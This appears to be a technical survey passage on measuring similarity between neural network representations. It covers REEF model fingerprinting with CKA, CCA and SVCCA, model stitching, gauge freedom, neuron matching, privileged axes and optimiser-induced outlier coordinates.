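Developers sometimes adapt someone else's language model and present it as their own. Comparing the weights may not reveal this, because further training changes them and reordering the neurons rearranges them. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare kernels instead. They run 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, through both models. They record the activations at layer 18 for the last word fragment of each question, then compute CKA between the two sets of activations. A high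 score counts as evidence that one model derives from the other.

Zhang and colleagues prove that CKA stays the same when the columns are reordered or all multiplied by one common factor. They call this rescaling column-wise, but rescaling a single neuron can change CKA, as tripling one did in the three-input example. This matters less for a residual stream with RMSNorm, where rescaling one coordinate is not an exact symmetry. None of the exact symmetries there changes CKA, so someone who wants to disguise a copied model can't lower the score with them alone.

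REEF also works after changes that do affect the model's function. Llemma is a version of Llama-2-7B trained on a further 700 billion word fragments. The direct similarity between the two models' weights is only 0.0098, but their CKA is 0.9962. CKA also stayed above 0.92 for pruned versions of Llama-2-7B, even though their layers were narrower. Zhang and colleagues tried to evade detection by training a copied model to have different activations, but this ruined its ability to produce language.

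A fingerprint must also give unrelated models low scores, and the evidence on this is much less favourable. Zhang and colleagues reported an average score of 0.2223 at layer 18 for models unrelated to Llama-2-7B. *SELF* (2025) found that the scores depend heavily on the inputs, with one unrelated model scoring 0.6783 on a collection of film reviews. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested the base and instruction-trained versions from seven families of mostly newer models, using the same layer and number of TruthfulQA questions as the original method.

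| Test at layer 18 | Average CKA, related models | Average CKA, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 0.997 | 0.222 |
| Tang and colleagues, seven families | 0.843 | 0.718 |
| Tang and colleagues, corrected for bias | 0.801 | 0.646 |

Part of the problem is statistical, because CKA tends to be too high when there are many more neurons than inputs. Tang and colleagues compared two matrices of random numbers, each with 200 rows (inputs) and 8,192 columns (neurons), and got a score of 0.976, which fell to 0.001 with a corrected estimate. But the correction did not separate related from unrelated language models. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated, and only 0.674 with its own instruction-trained version.

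Training seems to make unrelated models more alike. The corrected CKA averaged 0.69 over all pairs of the seven base models, and fell to 0.46 when Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones. This similarity is expected under the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on similar representations. But it is a serious problem for anyone who treats similarity as proof of copying. In a larger test with a threshold of 0.5, REEF flagged all 98 related pairs as related, but also all 672 unrelated ones.

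REEF does better at ranking a model's possible parents. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) scored 22 models with documented parents against up to 19 candidates each. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. Its scores therefore contain information about descent, even though a fixed threshold can produce false positives. It would be reasonable to use REEF to choose which models to investigate, but not to settle an ownership dispute.

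Both critical studies propose rival methods that score perfectly in their own tests, and they share an author, Hanzhou Wu, so independent tests would be valuable. Like REEF, Tang and colleagues' method ignores rotations. It measures how far each layer moves the residual stream, relative to the stream's length, and how far the stream has moved since the start. A single layer's kernel doesn't contain these distances, because they depend on inner products between the activations of different layers. REEF's weakness may therefore come from comparing one layer at a time rather than from ignoring the neurons' axes.

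### From inputs back to neurons

In all of these uses, a kernel over inputs can show which inputs a layer represents similarly, but not which neurons are responsible. The researchers could trace the block structure to blue and white backgrounds because each row of the kernel belonged to an image they could look at.

The three-input example shows why. Its kernel's leading eigenvector is u = (1, 1, 2). To see how much each neuron contributes to this pattern, we compute Xᵀu, which requires the activations themselves. For the original activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the result is (3, 3), so both neurons contribute equally. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, the result is (0, 4.24), so only the second neuron contributes. Switching off the first neuron would therefore weaken the pattern in the original layer but not in the rotated one, even though both layers have the same kernel.

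Similarity scores have the same limit. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare transformers trained from different random seeds, cautions that a high score does not identify which features the networks share. A kernel also does not show how the network produced a layer's responses, because it is a table of similarities between inputs and does not contain the neurons of a circuit or the weights that connect them.

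## The case for ignoring every invertible linear map

A hidden layer affects a network's output only through later layers, and the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden layer's activations. One can therefore argue that two hidden layers represent the same thing if a later layer could get the same weighted sums from both. On this view, stretching or shearing the activations matters no more than reordering the neurons, and kernels are too sensitive because stretching and shearing change them.

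Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues describe this view geometrically in *SVCCA* (2017). Each column of X holds one neuron's activations on the M inputs. They treat a layer as the subspace spanned by these columns, which contains every weighted sum of the layer's neurons. If A is invertible, the columns of X and XA span the same subspace, because new weights can undo A. In the three-input example, subtracting the second neuron from the first gives (1, −1, 0). If we triple the first neuron's activations, we get the same result by changing its weight from 1 to 1/3.

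### Canonical correlation and regression

CCA measures how closely two such subspaces line up. After centring both layers, it chooses weights for each layer so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. This gives the first canonical correlation. Each later pair of weighted sums is chosen the same way but must be uncorrelated with all earlier pairs, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations, or of their squares.

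We can also compute all the canonical correlations at once. Whitening replaces the centred activations X with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), whose columns are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. For layers of equal width, Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared correlation equals the CKA of the whitened activations. So CCA also compares kernels, but it first gives every direction the same variance.

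In the three-input example, whitening turns the original responses and their tripled copy into the same equilateral triangle, up to a rotation or reflection, so CCA gives 1. This score means that any weighted sum available from one layer is also available from the other, up to a constant. CKA gives a lower score, 0.85, because tripling changes the distances between responses.

Before applying CCA, SVCCA uses a singular value decomposition to find each layer's principal components and keeps just enough of them to explain 99 per cent of the variance. Raghu and colleagues explain why with three hypothetical layers. Layer A has 50 directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 of noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful ones. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations between A and B, and also between A and C. If the noise is weak, SVCCA's extra step cuts B to about 50 directions but leaves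 C with 200. However, the average correlation is still 1 in both comparisons, because SVCCA averages over the number of directions in the smaller layer. The number of directions that remain is what distinguishes B from C.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the network's accuracy depends on these directions. In a layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, keeping only the first 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping the whole layer. Keeping 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the first 20 directions. These results are a good reason to compare subspaces instead of single neurons, but they don't favour CCA over CKA, which also ignores how directions are spread over neurons.

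Linear regression is a simpler alternative. It predicts each neuron in one layer from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other and reports the fraction of variance explained, R². Invertible linear maps of the predicting layer don't change R², but stretching the predicted layer can. In the three-input example, the two neurons together predict the first neuron perfectly, but the first neuron alone explains only 62.5 per cent of the pair's variance. If we triple the first neuron's activations in the predicted layer, that figure rises to 92.5 per cent, because the first neuron, which is predicted perfectly, now accounts for more of the variance.

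### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether a later layer can use another network's activations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They join the front of one trained network to the back of another through a new layer and train only this layer. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the back.

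The kind of stitching layer determines which differences the test ignores. If the layer can only permute neurons, for example, the test ignores only permutations. For convolutional networks, Bansal and colleagues used a linear map that mixes the channels the same way at every position in the image. This map cannot undo scrambled positions, although CKA ignores the scrambling if it treats every channel at every position as a separate neuron.

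A powerful enough stitching layer could solve the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained front onto a trained back, and found a high penalty, especially at later layers. By contrast, when they stitched a network trained without labels to one trained with labels on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 percentage points at any layer, while CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score cannot. For example, a network trained on 10,000 images performed better when its front was replaced with the front of a network trained on 25,000.

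But a low penalty does not show that the two layers match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small ResNets, stitching can reach high accuracy even when the first network is cut at a much later layer than the second. They suggest that the stitching layer produces activations that work well in the second network but differ from the ones that network normally receives. Stitching is therefore better evidence that a later layer can use a representation than that two representations are alike.

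### Gauge freedom

In physics, a gauge freedom is a choice in how we describe a system that does not affect anything we can measure. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that the coordinates of a hidden layer are such a choice. If we apply an invertible map A to the layer and the next layer undoes it, the output stays the same, but the inner product of two responses x and y changes from xyᵀ to xGyᵀ, where G = AAᵀ. Cosine similarity and distance therefore depend on the metric G, which the network's function does not determine.

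In the three-input example, the response to input 3 has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two. Tripling the first neuron's activation changes these cosines to 0.95 and 0.32. Cain made similar changes to trained networks by transforming the activations just before a linear classifier and adjusting the classifier to compensate. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two responses changed by 0.13 on average. Cain writes that about 28 per cent of nearest neighbours changed. That seems too high, because the figure comes from a Jaccard overlap of 0.72, which is the number of neighbours present both before and after the transformation divided by the number present in either case. An input with this overlap keeps about eight of its ten neighbours.

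Stronger stretching had larger effects. In a CIFAR-10 network, when the transformation stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, 37 per cent of inputs got a new nearest neighbour.

These experiments confirm the algebra, but they don't show that training produces such differences, because Cain chose the transformations and inserted them after training. The transformed layer fed directly into a linear classifier, and Cain did not test transformers. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the freedom to change coordinates depends on where one records the activations. A claim about the model's function must at least hold under every change of coordinates that the architecture allows at that point.

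Attention heads are the clearest case for Cain's view. A head computes how much one word should draw on another by taking the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. We can apply any invertible map to the queries without changing this product if we apply the map's inverse transpose to the keys. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed inner product between queries is preserved by all these maps. For instance, doubling every query and halving every key has no effect on the head, but it quadruples the inner product of any two queries. Rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, reduces this freedom but generally still allows stretching. These weight changes don't affect the activations in the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust angles there.

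Cain suggests either using measures that ignore all invertible maps or whitening the activations before measuring angles. But whitening is also a choice of metric, and it can amplify noise. In the digits network, the variances of the principal components ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the weakest direction nearly 50 times as much as the strongest.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

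*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) takes the metric from the model's output vocabulary. A language model turns the text so far into a context vector c and has a word vector u for each word it might produce next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(c·u). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every u by Au and every c by (Aᵀ)⁻¹c leaves the probabilities the same. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not determine an inner product.

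Park and colleagues propose that concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. For example, one can change a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one such concept tells us little about its value on the other. This leads them to the inner product

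⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀS⁻¹u′,

where S is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the vocabulary. It isn't the only one that meets their conditions, and they say they have no principle for choosing among the candidates.

The formula solves the gauge problem for the last layer. If u becomes Au, then S becomes ASAᵀ, and the A's cancel. For context vectors, the matching inner product is cᵀSc′, the covariance over the vocabulary of the scores c·u and c′·u that the model gives each word in the two contexts. A kernel built this way therefore compares the model's outputs. It doesn't provide a way to compare earlier layers, which Park and colleagues leave for future work. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction to place words and contexts in one shared space.

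Park and colleagues tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly at right angles, while related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Adding the male-to-female direction to the context vector for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this kind of orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so right angles alone are weak evidence, though chance would not explain why related concepts overlap.

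In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the inner product helps to carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with S before finding the best rotation beat rotation alone 50.3 per cent of the time. Whitening with a fake matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat rotation alone 51.0 per cent of the time. Neither version helped noticeably. But Acharya and colleagues seem to have applied the formula for word vectors to directions taken from activations, for which the theory calls for the inverse matrix.

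Another of their results fits the theory better. Concept directions in the activations lay mostly where the word vectors vary little, while differences between word vectors lay mostly where they vary a lot. Park and colleagues' formula predicts this kind of contrast, because it multiplies a concept's word direction by S⁻¹ to get its context direction, and multiplying by S⁻¹ enlarges the low-variance part.

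### When every layer gets the same score

Kornblith and colleagues' main objection to ignoring every invertible linear map is a theorem. Suppose two layers have the same width, with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and each layer's responses to the inputs are linearly independent. Then any measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives both layers the same score.

To prove this, let X and Y be two such layers with M inputs and N neurons. We can add N − M rows to the bottom of X to make a square, invertible matrix X′, and do the same for Y to make Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and X′A = Y′. The first M rows of this equation give XA = Y. The measure must give X and XA the same score against any third layer, so it gives X and Y the same score too.

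Centring removes one dimension, so CCA already fails when N = M − 1, as in the three-input example. Whitening turns any three responses of two neurons into an equilateral triangle, unless they lie on a line. CCA would therefore have given 1 for almost any other pair of neurons, not just for the tripled copy. With a fourth input, the two layers would span planes in a three-dimensional space. Two such planes always share a line, so at least one of the two canonical correlations would still be 1.

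The theorem is consistent with the view that a representation is what a later layer can extract from it. With so many neurons, a linear layer can produce any outputs on those inputs from either representation. But we can't infer from this how the two layers compare on other inputs.

### More inputs, truncation and ridge penalties

Using more inputs reduces the correlation that arises by chance. If two layers of N neurons contain independent Gaussian noise, their mean squared canonical correlation over M inputs is N/(M − 1) on average. For 512 neurons, that is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.01 with 50,000. Williams and colleagues found that in trained convolutional networks, too, measures that ignore more transformations needed more inputs to give stable values. This may partly explain why CCA matched layers well in Kornblith and colleagues' transformers, which they compared on 75,804 word fragments,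 but badly in their convolutional networks. They compared the convolutional networks on 50,000 images, and an early layer has about 16,000 neurons, counting every channel at every position.

To compare two copies of the same convolutional layer, Raghu and colleagues treat each position in each image as a separate input and each channel as one neuron. This gives far more inputs and far fewer neurons, although neighbouring positions are not independent. Enough inputs can be harder to collect for other kinds of layer. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, and find it unnatural for a comparison to need more data than training did.

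Another reply is to discard weak directions before applying CCA. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) uses CCA to test whether two networks' representations differ only by a linear map, and it discards weak directions because noise in them can produce spuriously high correlations. SVCCA discards them too, but as a result it no longer ignores every invertible map. If we divide the first neuron's activations in the three-input example by ten, the weaker principal component has only 0.7 per cent of the variance, and SVCCA drops it, even though a later layer could still use it by applying larger weights. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a range of truncation thresholds in the layer-matching test on convolutional networks, and none revealed the layers' order.

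A gentler option is a ridge penalty, which reduces the contribution of weighted sums that need large weights. A principal component with variance v gets the weight v/(v + κ), where κ is the strength of the penalty. With a suitable normalisation, κ = 0 gives the mean squared correlation of CCA for layers of equal width, and the score approaches linear CKA as κ grows. Penalising only one of the two layers leads to linear regression instead.

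In the earlier example, each of two layers had one direction with variance 10 and another with variance 1. The table shows how the penalty changes their score.

| Penalty κ | Score if only the large direction matches | Score if only the small direction matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Very large (CKA) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Williams and colleagues get a similar range of measures by partly whitening the activations. A parameter α runs from 0, where the measure ignores every invertible linear map, to 1, where it ignores only rotations and reflections. They note that α usually has to be above 0 because full whitening is unstable when some directions have almost no variance.

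A moderate penalty arguably fits the idea of readability better than CCA does, since a real layer has weights of limited size and can read strong directions more easily than weak ones. But it's hard to choose the size of the penalty. Kornblith and colleagues considered using cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out data, but objected that this takes a lot of computation and that the result would depend on the number of inputs. They also think a penalty makes it less clear what "similarity" means.

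## The case for matching individual neurons

CCA and linear regression ignore more differences between layers than kernels do, but other researchers object that even kernels ignore too much. A nonlinearity such as ReLU or tanh acts on each neuron separately, so reordering a hidden layer's neurons preserves the network's function, but a general rotation doesn't. There are also far more rotations than orderings, since a layer of 512 neurons has finitely many orderings, while a rotation of it depends on 130,816 continuous angles. If single neurons carry meaning, a measure that ignores rotations can't detect it.

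### The distribution of neurons

Each column of X lists one neuron's responses to the M inputs, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Each tuning curve is a point in M-dimensional space, so a layer of N neurons is a cloud of N points. Reordering the neurons relabels the points but doesn't move them. The cloud, or the distribution that gives each of its points a weight of 1/N, therefore contains everything about the activations except the neurons' order.

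The kernel, divided by N, is the second moment of this distribution. Its entry for inputs i and j is the average, over neurons, of the response to i times the response to j. Different distributions can have the same second moment. In the three-input example, the tuning curves are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). After the 45-degree rotation, they are (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 1.41). The rotation leaves the kernel unchanged but lowers the average cubed response to input 1 from 0.5 to 0.35.

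If the neurons' activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the kernel fully determines that distribution, which is why theories of wide networks can start from kernels. After training, the activations may instead form a few tight clusters, and the kernel doesn't show where those clusters are.

### Pairing the neurons of two layers

Researchers usually match neurons by computing the correlation between every tuning curve in one layer and every tuning curve in the other, then looking for the pairing with the highest average correlation. Correlation ignores a neuron's average activation and any positive rescaling of its activations. This suits a ReLU layer, because permutations and positive rescalings are the changes it allows.

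In the three-input example, the first original neuron correlates at 0.87 with the first rotated neuron and at 0.5 with the second. The second original neuron correlates at −0.87 with the first rotated neuron and at 0.5 with the second. Pairing first with first and second with second gives an average correlation of 0.68, and the other pairing gives −0.18. So the best match between the two layers is 0.68, although their CKA is 1.

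An assignment algorithm finds the best pairing quickly, even with hundreds of neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, explain why by comparing the problem to transport. Each neuron in one layer is a warehouse with one unit of goods, each neuron in the other is a customer who needs one unit, and the cost of a delivery is the squared distance between the two tuning curves. If warehouses may split their goods among customers, finding the cheapest plan is a linear programme, which is easy to solve. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that at least one of the cheapest plans is a permutation, in which no warehouse splits its goods.

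The same idea works for layers of different widths, where a one-to-one pairing is impossible. Let uᵢ be the tuning curves of a layer with N₁ neurons and vⱼ those of a layer with N₂ neurons. The soft-matching distance is

d = √(min Σ Pᵢⱼ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖²),

where the minimum is over tables P of non-negative numbers whose rows each add up to 1/N₁ and whose columns each add up to 1/N₂. This is the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds of neurons, a standard distance between probability distributions. It obeys the triangle inequality, and for layers of equal width it equals the one-to-one distance divided by √N. Replacing the squared distances with correlations, and minimising with maximising, gives a soft-matching score.

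For example, suppose we duplicate the first neuron of the three-input layer, which makes a layer of three neurons. Each original neuron has a weight of 1/2 to distribute, and each neuron in the new layer must receive 1/3. The first original neuron can fill one of the two identical neurons and half of the other. The second original neuron must fill the remaining half, even though its correlation with that neuron is −0.5, so the score is 0.75. Soft matching therefore depends on how many neurons of each kind a layer has, as a comparison of distributions should.

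A simpler rule, semi-matching, pairs each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other layer, even if several neurons share the same partner. Khosla and Williams show that this can mislead, using an example in which two uncorrelated three-neuron layers both score 1 against a third layer that contains all six of their neurons. Soft matching gives both a score of 0.5 against that third layer.

### Do separately trained networks share their axes?

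Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from different random weights. Each reached about 59 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers then correlated the activations of units in different copies over ImageNet's validation images. In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1, while the worst-matched had about 0.3 even under semi-matching, which lets several units share the same match. Some features therefore appear in every network and others in only one.

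One-to-one matching often did much worse than semi-matching on the poorly matched units. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network uses six filters for faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. They also report that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the units that span them. Their results give some support to both neuron matching and subspace comparison.

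A correlation above zero doesn't show that the axes matter, because the best of many pairings will correlate somewhat by chance. Khosla and Williams use a better baseline. They rotate one network's activations in steps from the original axes to random ones, recomputing the soft-matching score each time. If the original axes are arbitrary, rotation shouldn't lower the score. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures or had learned from different datasets.

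In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) repeated the test on larger networks trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, they compared two training runs at every convolutional layer. The table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores across layers.

| Network | Original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
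| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

Rotation lowered the score in almost every layer, but the size of the drop varied widely. In one ResNet50 layer, the original axes scored only about 3 per cent higher than the rotated ones, while in one ResNet18 layer they scored about three times as high. This is strong evidence that training favours some axes over others in these networks. The rotated scores are still high, so much of the raw permutation score comes from similarities that don't depend on the axes.

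Kapoor and colleagues also aligned the same layers with the best rotation and with the best linear map. Rotations scored well above permutations and nearly as high as general linear maps. So the networks' geometry matches more closely than their individual neurons do, and allowing stretching and shearing adds little. These results favour kernels over measures that are unchanged by any invertible map, although they also show that kernels miss something. Nearly all the alignment appeared in the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off, which suggests that the alignment depends more on the images and the architecture than on the finished solution to the task.

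Brains may have privileged axes too. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. It also reports that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than other axes would.

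Matching can reveal differences that looser measures miss. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Linear regression predicted activity in three visual pathways about equally well from all four models. Soft matching gave higher scores to convolutional networks than to transformers, and to the pathway that neuroscientists associate with recognising objects than to the other two. But each point in a brain scan averages many neurons, so this comparison matches small patches of brain rather than single cells.

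Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared axes benefit a network or are only a side effect of training (*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*). They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective that either raised or lowered a layer's soft-matching score with a reference network. Classification accuracy was higher in the networks that matched the reference, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. The result fits the idea that some axes suit a pointwise nonlinearity better than others. But a network can also lower its soft-matching score by representing different information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

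### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

A few coordinates of a transformer's residual stream often have far larger values than the rest. The nonlinearity can't explain these privileged axes, because none acts on the residual stream directly and rotation can even be an exact symmetry there. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) studies these coordinates in BERT, an early language model, where the same ones stand out in layer after layer. Switching one off by setting only 24 parameters to zero can noticeably reduce accuracy.

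A random direction in the residual stream would mix hundreds of coordinates and wouldn't stand out in this way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Nelson Elhage and colleagues with the hypothesis that the optimiser is responsible. Most language models train with Adam, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the first gradient is (1, 0.1). Gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second, while Adam's first step is equally long along both. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (1.005, 0), Adam moves only along the first axis. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even when the loss doesn't.

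Several experiments support this explanation. *S2D* (2026) reviews work in which activations had an excess kurtosis above 100 when networks were trained with Adam, and much lower with stochastic gradient descent. Excess kurtosis measures how extreme the largest values are, and is 0 for a Gaussian. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's running averages in a rotated basis. Training with OrthoAdam almost eliminated the outlier activations.

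Adam also benefits from the usual axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) finds that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of all the parameters, though this affects ResNets less than transformers. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) varies only the degree to which the optimiser scales coordinates separately. On a test problem at a fixed learning rate, the error fell from 0.576 with ordinary Adam to 0.201 with a version that scales all coordinates equally. That version needed about eight times as many steps to fit the training data.

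These coordinates are privileged, but they are weak evidence that neurons are the natural units of a network's computation. S2D reviews a case in which rotating the training basis removed the outliers with no loss of performance. Switching off the outliers in a finished model still does damage, because the later layers have learned to rely on them. A model trained in another basis would not have learned to do so.

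### One kernel, several codes

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, show how much the neurons can differ when kernels are alike. They study very wide networks in the feature-learning regime that sort inputs into classes, with Bayesian sampling of the weights. They call the set of classes that activate a neuron its code.

The codes depend on the nonlinearity. In a linear network, every neuron responds to every class with its own strength, which van Meegen and Sompolinsky call analog coding. With a sigmoidal nonlinearity, the coding is redundant, and large groups of neurons share each code. With ReLU, it is sparse, and only a few neurons have codes. In their demonstration with 500 neurons and two classes, the kernels look similar in all three cases.

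Suppose two layers each have 1,000 neurons and receive inputs from two classes. In the redundant layer, 500 neurons respond with 1 to the first class only, and the other 500 respond with 1 to the second class only. In the sparse layer, one neuron responds only to the first class and another only to the second, each with a value of about 22.4, the square root of 500. The other 998 are silent. In both layers, the kernel entry is 500/1,000 = 0.5 for two inputs from the same class and 0 for two inputs from different classes. The kernels are identical, so CKA between the layers is 1. But deleting one active neuron removes 0.2 per cent of the response to a class in the redundant layer and all of it in the sparse layer.

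Redundant and sparse codes break permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons always gives an equally probable solution, but sampling may never reach it. In the linear network, sampling explores all the solutions, so a neuron's outgoing weights keep changing. In the sigmoidal network, each neuron's outgoing weights settle at one of a few values, one for each code. The solutions then form separate branches that differ in which neurons have which code.

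This gives neuron matching a theoretical basis in nonlinear networks. If two sigmoidal networks have the same codes in the same proportions, we can pair their neurons closely. In linear networks, the outgoing weights have a Gaussian distribution and no stable groups exist to match. The theory covers fully connected networks with Gaussian priors, so we can't use it to determine which scheme a large convolutional network or transformer uses.

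### When linear agreement forces neurons to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that the choice between linear and neuron-level comparison often hardly matters. They prove that under certain conditions, two networks whose layers agree up to a linear map must also agree neuron by neuron. The theory's name refers to the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer kinds of network can solve it.

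A layer's neurons compute totals z before the nonlinearity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's totals into the other's for every input, without merging distinct totals. They are strongly aligned if each neuron in one network has a partner in the other, meaning that its total is a multiple of that single neuron's total. The first theorem is that if two ReLU networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every neuron used for the task in the earlier layer has its own partner in the other network. A neuron is used if its total crosses zero on the task's inputs and its outgoing weights aren't all zero.

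The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU function. As a neuron's total crosses zero, the totals in the next layer change slope. A linear map can't move these bends, and it can erase one only by merging distinct totals. If the next layers of the two networks agree up to a linear map, their bends must occur in the same places. A layer with two neurons bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. Rotating the totals by 45 degrees before the ReLU moves the bends to z₁ = z₂ and z₁ = −z₂, so the next layers can no longer agree. Only reordering and rescaling the neurons leaves the bends in place.

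The theorem also gives a lower bound on the share of neurons that have partners. If no network of the same architecture can solve the task using fewer than 400 of the 512 neurons in a layer, that share is at least 78 per cent. A second version allows small errors in the linear agreement, but its bound contains a constant that Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate.

A further result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, requires linear agreement only at the final layer. If the networks have no redundant neurons, strong alignment then spreads backwards through the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with probability zero under any smooth distribution. They leave open whether training favours these exceptional weights and how close real networks come to having no redundant neurons.

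Real networks fall short of exact alignment. Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of AlexNet-like networks that were close to linear agreement before each nonlinearity but much further from it afterwards. They read this as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities. It also suggests that many neurons have no exact partner, because if each neuron's summed input were a positive multiple of its partner's, ReLU would preserve the match.

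Yamins and Nayebi show that a near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good alignment by rotation and rescaling, which is a kind of weak alignment. So by the theory, if the totals of two networks have nearly the same kernels at two adjacent layers, their used neurons should match too. Networks with matching neurons can still have different kernels, because strong alignment ignores how many copies of each neuron a layer has. In the three-input example, adding one copy of the first neuron lowers CKA to 0.97, and adding 99 lowers it to 0.80.

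In transformers, neuron-level matching follows for the feed-forward blocks, and a version of it holds for whole attention heads. It doesn't follow for the residual stream, where linear agreement can spread from layer to layer without fixing any axes. Yamins and Nayebi think this explains why Kapoor and colleagues failed to find privileged axes in vision transformers. If they are right, researchers should look for meaningful single neurons inside a transformer's blocks.

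### Merging needs the permutation itself

A similarity score is enough to tell whether two layers are alike, but some tasks, such as merging two trained networks by averaging their weights, require knowing which neuron corresponds to which. Li and colleagues suggested in 2015 that matching neurons first might make such averaging work, and *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (2020) pairs neurons by their activations on a fixed set of inputs before combining two networks.

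The two small ReLU networks from Godfrey and colleagues' example show why we need to match neurons before averaging networks. The first has hidden weights (1, 0) and (0, 2) and output weights (3, 0) and (0, 1). The second computes the same function with its hidden neurons swapped. Averaging their weights gives both hidden neurons the weights (0.5, 1), and the output weights become (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5). For the input (1, 1), the merged network outputs 4.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 2. If we first swap the second network's neurons back, the average is the same as the first network.

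The two hidden layers have identical kernels, so comparing them can't show that neurons need to be swapped. A rotation wouldn't help either, because it isn't a symmetry of a ReLU layer.

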